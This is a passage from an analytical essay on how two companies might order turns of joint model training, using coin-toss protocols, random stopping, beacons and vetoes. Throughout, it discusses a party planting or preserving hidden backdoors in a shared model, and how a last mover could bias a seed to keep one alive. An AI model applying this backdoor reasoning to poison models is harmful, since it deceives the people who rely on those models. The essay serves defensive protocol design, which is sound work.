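The last participant in a ceremony has a small advantage. C sees the pair 16, 9 before it chooses, so it can try several secrets and keep the one whose result it likes best. If it prefers an odd first entry, it can use the secret 2 instead of 7, which makes that entry 3 instead of 18.

The designers of the first ceremonies took this seriously. In Zcash's 2016 ceremony, each of the six participants had to commit to its secret in advance. Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, a post by one of the designers, explains that everyone therefore had to stay available until the end, and that the procedure would have stopped if anyone dropped out.

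In *Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model*, Bowe, Gabizon and Miers (2017) removed the commitments, so participants could arrive, contribute and leave. They closed each of the ceremony's two phases with a random beacon, a public source that produces unpredictable values at set times. Bingol explains in *Multi-party Setup Ceremony for Generating Tokamak zk-SNARK Parameters* that the beacon's value goes into the list like another participant's secret, except that everyone can see it and repeat the calculation. C can still choose its secret after seeing B's list, but it can't predict what the beacon will do to the result.

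Good beacons are hard to build. Many ceremonies took the beacon's value from a recent blockchain block, which the people who produce blocks can influence. In 2021 Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, in *Snarky Ceremonies*, proved that a widely used proof system doesn't need the beacon. The last participant can slightly bias the parameters, but this doesn't help it forge a proof, as long as at least one participant in each phase was honest. Their security proof uses standard idealisations of the hash function and of the attacker's arithmetic. It also covers ceremonies that used a weak beacon, because the beacon can be counted as one more dishonest participant.

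Wang and colleagues list more than 40 real ceremonies. The largest received 141,416 contributions, each taking about three minutes. Someone who trusts none of the other participants need only take part, at any point in the ceremony. None of the ceremonies was ideal, however, and all relied on a central coordinator. The instructions themselves can also be wrong. Participants in the 2016 Zcash ceremony followed theirs correctly, but the resulting parameters included unnecessary elements, specified in the original research paper, that would have let an attacker counterfeit coins.

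### Why the last turn is safer in a ceremony

In both a ceremony and a training run, each party receives a file, changes it and passes it on. But in a ceremony, each party contributes only one or a few secret numbers, and the rules define exactly which changes are valid, so a checker can confirm within moments that C's list follows from B's. A valid turn of training depends on a whole dataset, and the other company can confirm it only by repeating the work or waiting for a proof that takes a great deal of computation. Even a confirmed turn may have used poisoned data.

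One honest turn also has a much larger effect in a ceremony than in training. Multiplying by a random secret makes every possible τ equally likely, which wipes out whatever the other participants knew about it, including those who move later. An honest turn of training changes the weights only a little at each step and must leave much of the earlier content in place, because the companies are paying for that content. A could destroy B's backdoor by replacing all the weights with random numbers, but that would destroy the assistant too. A ceremony has nothing to preserve, since one random τ is as good as another.

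Training a model on A's data and then B's usually gives a different model from training on B's and then A's. If the turns were multiplications instead, their order wouldn't matter, because 3 × 5 × 7 equals 7 × 5 × 3.

A and B could still use the random beacon to choose the seed and the data for their shared final stage, once both have committed to θ2. They would need to be more careful about bias than the designers of a ceremony, because Kohlweiss and colleagues' proof that a slight bias is harmless applies to proof parameters, and no similar proof exists for seeds. Someone who could influence the beacon might run the final stage with several possible values and try to steer the beacon toward the one that best preserved a backdoor.

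To make the last turn harmless, an honest party would need a training step that keeps the model's useful abilities and makes everything else about the model independent of what earlier parties did. The repair methods of Goldwasser and colleagues do this for decision trees and simple formulas, but no known training step does it for arbitrary neural networks.

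## Whether any order protects everyone equally

If A and B can't make the last turn harmless, they can at least try to share the risk fairly. Whether an order of turns does so depends on what equal protection means. There are at least three candidates:

- Equal shares: each party's training has the same influence on the model's visible behaviour.
- Equal chances: before the run begins, each party is equally likely to make the final change.
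- Individual safety: a party that follows the rules gets a model free of the others' hidden behaviour, even if all the others work together against it.

Equal shares and equal chances only compare the parties with one another, so both can hold while everyone is unprotected. Individual safety sets a minimum for each party. The closest concept in cryptography is maximin fairness, which *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) defines for participants who stake money on a random result. It requires that an honest participant's expected reward not fall noticeably, even when everyone else colludes.

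### Fixed and rotating orders

If A trains first and B second, B trains last. Shorter turns can even out their visible shares of the training, but they don't give both an equal chance to exploit the last turn, because B knows from a published schedule such as ABAB that the fourth turn is the final one. B can behave perfectly in the second turn and insert something only in the fourth.

The companies could swap places with each model, so that A goes last this year and B goes last next year. Over two years their chances are equal, but the company that goes first is still exposed in each model. The company that goes last this year could also cheat and then leave the arrangement before the next model.

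### Drawing lots for the last turn

Companies A and B can decide who goes last by a coin toss. Each picks a random bit and publishes a hash of that bit combined with a long random number, which keeps the other from working out the bit from the hash. Both then reveal their bits and random numbers. If the bits match, A goes last, and otherwise B does. A company that refuses to reveal goes first.

That forfeit rule makes the draw fair. If A reveals first, B knows the result before A does and could quit after losing, but quitting also gives A the last turn, so B can change the outcome only to its own disadvantage. The cryptographer Manuel Blum devised the scheme, and *On the (Im)possibility of Game-Theoretically Fair Leader Election Protocols* (Klein, Komargodski and Zhu, 2024) uses it as the building block for larger draws. The scheme depends on both companies wanting the last turn. If B sometimes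 preferred to go first, the forfeit would no longer punish it.

Larger groups can hold a knockout tournament. Four companies pair off for two tosses, and the winners toss again for the last turn. An honest company wins each toss with probability at least 1/2, whoever its opponent is, so it gets the last turn at least a quarter of the time. Chung, Chan and colleagues explain in *Game-Theoretic Fairness Meets Multi-Party Protocols* (2021) that no coalition can raise its own chance of winning such a tournament or lower an honest player's. With three companies, A and B could toss first, and the winner could then face C in a draw that C wins one time in three.

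The companies can't safely replace the tournament with a single round in which everyone commits and then reveals. Klein and colleagues prove that one round can't guarantee an honest participant more than a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance among n participants when all the others collude. For three companies that is 1/4 instead of 1/3, and for ten it is 1/512 instead of 1/10. The colluders wait for the honest participant's number and then decide which of them should drop out. The tournament's few extra messages take almost no time compared with weeks of training, so the companies have little reason to skip it.

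It is better to hold the draw just before the last turn begins, because an outside intruder who learned the result early would know which company's computers to break into. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2009) similarly warns that when lots decide who starts a protocol, an attacker may wait for the result before choosing whom to corrupt.

A and B could also draw lots before every turn. In the toy model of alternation, where a fraction a of the earlier model survives each turn, each company's share of the visible behaviour would then be 50% on average, with a standard deviation of

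½ × √((1 − a)/(1 + a))

With a = 0.9 this is about 11 percentage points, so shares of 40% and 60% would be quite common. Strict alternation with the same turns always gives 47% and 53%. Drawing lots once for the last turn, and alternating before it, therefore gives equal chances and more even shares. This is an original calculation, and no one has tried it on a real model.

Neither kind of draw provides individual safety. The winner can plant a backdoor just as B could under the fixed order, and the loser can't remove it.

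### Stopping at a random moment

Suppose instead that nobody knows which turn is the last. A starts, the companies alternate, and after each turn the run ends with probability q. A is last if the run ends after turn 1, 3, 5 and so on:

P(A is last) = q + q(1 − q)² + q(1 − q)⁴ + … = 1/(2 − q)

This derivation is also original.

| Chance of stopping after a turn (q) | Average number of turns | A is last | B never gets a turn |
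|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 66.7% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 52.6% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.3% | 1% |

The remaining advantage belongs to the company that trains first, and tossing a coin to decide who starts removes it. The companies could complete a set number of turns before random stopping begins, to guarantee that B gets to train.

The companies can use another toss to decide whether to stop. After A delivers a checkpoint, each company commits to a digit from 0 to 9, and the run ends if the two digits add up to 0 or 10, which happens one time in ten. A wants to stop there and B wants to continue. If A refuses to reveal its digit, the run continues, and if B refuses, the run ends, so, as before, refusing hurts only the company that refuses.

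This is harder with three or more companies. After A's turn, A wants to stop and everyone else wants to continue. Chung and colleagues give a protocol for groups divided in this way, in which no coalition can raise its members' total reward by cheating. They also prove that no protocol can fully protect an honest participant against a coalition of all the others. In their protocol, for example, B could collude with A by refusing to reveal, which would end the run on A's model. B would give up its own chance and the pair would gain nothing overall, but C would lose its chance too. If at least two participants want each result, no protocol can provide even the guarantee about total reward.

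Random endings have worked better in auctions. *Parachain theory*, a research page from the blockchain company Parity, summarises a 2021 analysis by Samuel Häfner and Alistair Stewart of an auction in which two bidders always move in the same order. Ending the auction at random raised more money and made the auction more attractive to the bidder whose rival could react to its bids. This is probably because a bidder who waits until the final moment to make a serious offer may be too late, so both bid seriously from early on.

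The same pressure gives both companies a reason to plant backdoors in every turn. If B inserts a backdoor in only one turn, that turn is unlikely to be the last, so B does better to insert or refresh it each time, and A can reason in the same way. Suppose planted behaviour keeps 95% of its strength through one of the other company's short turns. Whenever the run stops, the model then contains the last mover's backdoor at full strength and the other company's at 95%. The companies' chances are nearly equal, but neither is safe from the other's backdoor. Under the fixed order, B at least had three weeks of its own training to wear down whatever A had planted.

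Random stopping can still discourage cheating that the other company has a chance of noticing. Suppose an insertion is worth g to B if the run ends immediately. If the run continues, A detects the insertion with probability d and cancels the deal, which costs B an amount V. Ignoring anything A might discover after the end, inserting pays only if

q × g > (1 − q) × d × V

When B knows that its turn is the last, q is 1, the right-hand side is zero, and B always gains by inserting the backdoor. With q = 0.1 and d = 0.5, B gains only if the backdoor is worth more than 4.5 times the rest of the collaboration. If A can't detect the backdoor at all, d is zero and random stopping doesn't deter B.

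Game theorists found a similar pattern in secret sharing, where several people each hold a piece of a secret and want to learn all of it. If everyone knows which round is last, nobody has a reason to send their piece in that round, because the others can't retaliate afterward. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. *Rational Secret Sharing Revisited* (2006) reports that Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague used this argument to rule out every protocol with a fixed number of rounds. They found protocols without a fixed limit that work for three or more people, but claimed that none exists for two.

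| Order | Visible shares | Chance of being last | Individual safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, A then B | Uneven unless B's turn is shorter | 0% and 100% | No: B can insert once, at the end |
| Rotating on a schedule | Nearly even if turns are short | 0% and 100% | No: B can insert once, at the end |
| Lot for the last turn | Even on average | 50% each | No: the winner can insert |
| Random stop, q = 0.1 | Nearly even if turns are short and the run is long | 53% and 47% | No: both can insert in every turn |

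### A coin toss that one side can abandon

The tosses for turns work because each company has a known preference, so a forfeit can punish whoever quits. A forfeit doesn't work when the companies draw the seed for a shared final stage, because A doesn't know which seeds would help B's backdoor survive and so can't choose a replacement that B would dislike. A and B would need a draw that neither can bias in any direction, a property cryptographers call strong fairness.

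Without commitments, the last player to speak has complete control over the result, as B would when averaging updates. *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model* (Dodis, 2006) gives the example of players who each announce a bit and combine the bits so that changing any one changes the result. The last player has seen the other bits, so it can choose the result by choosing its own.

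Commitments reduce this power but don't eliminate it. Suppose B wants the result 1, and A reveals first. If B sees that the result is 1, it reveals too. If the result is 0, B claims that its computer has crashed. A still needs a result, so it tosses a coin of its own, which comes up 1 half the time. B's chance of getting 1 is

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

If half of all seeds would leave B's backdoor working, B could use this trick to raise its chance of a favourable seed from 50% to 75%. The bias is the distance from 1/2, so here it is 1/4. *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri, 2018) gives the same figure for Blum's protocol.

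The companies could randomise who reveals last. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) proposes this for blockchains. Each participant hashes its secret twice and publishes the result. Everyone then reveals the inner hash, and these hashes together determine the order of revealing the secrets. Nobody can arrange to be last, but whoever is last can still withhold its secret by forfeiting a deposit. In the toss between A and B, a random order without a deposit would give B the advantage only half the time and lower its chance from 3/4 to 5/8. Lee and Gee leave formal security proofs to future work.

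### Why more rounds don't remove the bias

Longer conversations can reduce the bias further, but only up to a point. In 1986 the computer scientist Richard Cleve proved that no two-party protocol can remove it entirely. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considers protocols with r rounds, where each round is a message from A followed by one from B. For every such protocol, one party has an efficient way to give the other's result a bias of at least

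ε/(4r + 1)

Here 1/2 + ε is the probability that A and B get the same result when both are honest. If they always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound is 1/(8r + 2). That is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds and 0.12 for a hundred.

The proof tracks each party's default, which is the bit it would use if the other sent nothing more. Before any messages are exchanged, the two defaults are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time, and at the end they always match. The chance of a match must therefore rise from 1/2 to 1 over 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by 1/(4r) or more.

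Whoever sends that message can exploit it. Suppose that B's default matches A's 60% of the time before A's message and 65% afterwards, and that A wants B to end up with 0. A calculates its own default first. If it is 0, A sends the message and then quits, and otherwise it quits at once. B ends up with 0 with probability

½ × 0.65 + ½ × 0.40 = 52.5%

In the first case, B's newer default has a 65% chance of matching A's 0. In the second, B's older default has a 40% chance of differing from A's 1. Cleve lists 4r + 1 simple quitting strategies like these, none of which requires breaking a code or sending a false message. Cleve proves that their average bias is at least the bound, so at least one of them must reach it.

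For more than twenty years, the best protocols known had a much larger bias, of order 1/√r. They repeated Blum's toss many times and took the majority result. Moran and colleagues then found a protocol whose bias is within about a factor of two of Cleve's bound. In the simple version, a trusted dealer secretly picks one of the r rounds. Before that round, A and B receive unrelated random bits. From that round on, both receive the same bit, which is the result. If one party quits, the other uses the bit it received in the previous round.

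A cheat can gain only by quitting in exactly the secret round. Before that round, the other party holds a random bit unrelated to anything the cheat has seen, and after it, the other party already has the result. The cheat hits the secret round with probability at most 1/r, and even then the other party's random bit is the one the cheat wants only half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2r). A refined version roughly halves the bias. A and B can replace the dealer with a cryptographic protocol that splits each bit between them, so that neither can read a bit until the other sends its half.

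Cleve's bound doesn't apply when a majority of the participants are honest. Perfectly fair coin tosses are then possible if everyone hears the same messages over a shared channel. Two parties can't use this exception, because one cheat is half the group. A third company would help if at most one of the three were dishonest, but A would have to believe that C wasn't working with B.

With a random beacon, the companies would not run the toss themselves, but a large enough group may be able to manipulate the beacon. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* (2025) examines the Ethereum blockchain's random values, which many participants produce in turn. According to the analysis, a group that temporarily controlled a third of the participants could secure a particular future slot 99.5% of the time.

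### Where the comparison with training holds

If one party may quit and the other must then carry on, Cleve's theorem applies directly to any random value that A and B draw together, such as the seed or the data sample for their final stage. If A may instead cancel the whole deal when B quits, Blum's coin toss is enough, because B can no longer get a second chance by quitting after an unlucky draw.

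The defaults in Cleve's proof also resemble checkpoints, though more loosely. When A quits a toss, it chooses between two defaults that B would hold at different moments, rather than writing B's result itself. Similarly, a company that may stop a training run at any time chooses which checkpoint becomes the final model.

The comparison fails for hidden behaviour, because Cleve's theorem limits how evenly two parties can draw a random bit, not what else a message might contain. A and B could draw every seed perfectly fairly and still end up with a backdoored model. Adding rounds also doesn't help in the same way. The secret round in Moran and colleagues' protocol protects an honest party because a cheater can quit only once and will probably pick the wrong moment. A company that trains in many turns can insert hidden behaviour in all of them, so it doesn't have to guess which turn is last.

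Proofs of correct behaviour can't prevent bias in a coin toss, because the attacker sends only correct messages and then stops. They can help in training, where the danger lies in the content of a turn, but only as far as they cover the data. Cleve's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a clean joint model for two rivals. The exception for honest majorities doesn't guarantee one either, since a perfectly fair toss can't remove poisoned examples from someone's data.

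### Rejecting the final model

A can already refuse θ2 for its own use. The companies could also agree to let either one veto the final model, which would return both to an earlier checkpoint. The effect of a veto depends heavily on which checkpoint they return to. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and assume that B trains last.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use a clean θ2 | 10 | 10 |
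| Both use θ2 with B's backdoor | −20 | 16 |
| Veto, back to the starting weights θ0 | 4 | 4 |
| Veto, back to A's checkpoint θ1 | 12 | 1 |

Suppose a veto leads back to θ0, and A vetoes whenever its tests raise an alarm. If the tests detect a backdoor with probability d, cheating is worth

16 × (1 − d) + 4 × d = 16 − 12d

to B. Honest work is worth 10, ignoring false alarms, so the veto deters B if d is above 50%. With a detector that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, cheating would be worth 5.2 and honesty 9.7. These figures assume that B can't try out versions on the detector first.

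If A's tests can't distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, an alarm is equally likely for both. Cheating then yields more than honesty unless A vetoes every time. Without useful tests, A should accept θ2 only if it thinks the chance of a backdoor is below 20%, because at 20% the expected value of accepting falls to 4.

A also has to be willing to carry out its threat to veto. Suppose A trusts B and puts the chance of cheating at 1%. After an alarm from the same detector, the chance of a backdoor is still only about 15%. Accepting θ2 is then worth about 5.4 to A and a veto is worth 4, so A would ignore the alarm. If B expects this, the veto doesn't deter B, and A's trust is no longer justified. The companies could avoid this problem with a contract in which an alarm triggers the fallback automatically.

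Going back to θ1 would punish B more severely. B would receive only 1, so a detection rate above 40% would deter it. But A would prefer this fallback to a clean joint model, perhaps because θ1 contains A's training and nothing that helps B compete. A would veto honest work, or threaten to unless B paid. B would lose 9 from a veto, so it might well pay, or it might refuse to train in the first place.

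A fallback to θ1 is also dangerous because A could plant a backdoor in θ1, wait for B to train, and then veto θ2. The veto would leave A's model in use and make A the last mover. The same could happen in a long alternation if a veto always restored the most recent checkpoint before the disputed turn. A safer fallback is a model that neither company trained alone, such as the public model they started from.

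*Distributed Protocols for Leader Election*, by Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, shows under a similar condition that a group can choose a leader fairly, with no member gaining by cheating. The condition is that everyone prefers having some leader to having none. The corresponding condition for A and B is that each prefers every clean joint model to the fallback. In the example, this holds when the fallback is θ0, because both value a clean θ2 at 10 and θ0 at 4, but it fails when the fallback is θ1.

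With θ0 as the fallback, the veto gives each company limited protection. A company that always refuses will never run the other's weights, but it still bears the cost of its own training and can't take back anything its checkpoint revealed about its data. The veto doesn't guarantee either company the benefits of collaboration, because the other can refuse too.

A could also veto θ2 and then keep using the file in private or train its own model on θ2's answers. To reduce this risk, A could run its tests on a sealed machine and receive the weights only after accepting them, but then it couldn't inspect them as freely.

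False alarms become a bigger problem as the group grows. If ten companies each have a veto and an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a model with no backdoor would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. Requiring two vetoes to block a model would raise that to about 91%, but if only one company found a backdoor, it could not block the model on its own.
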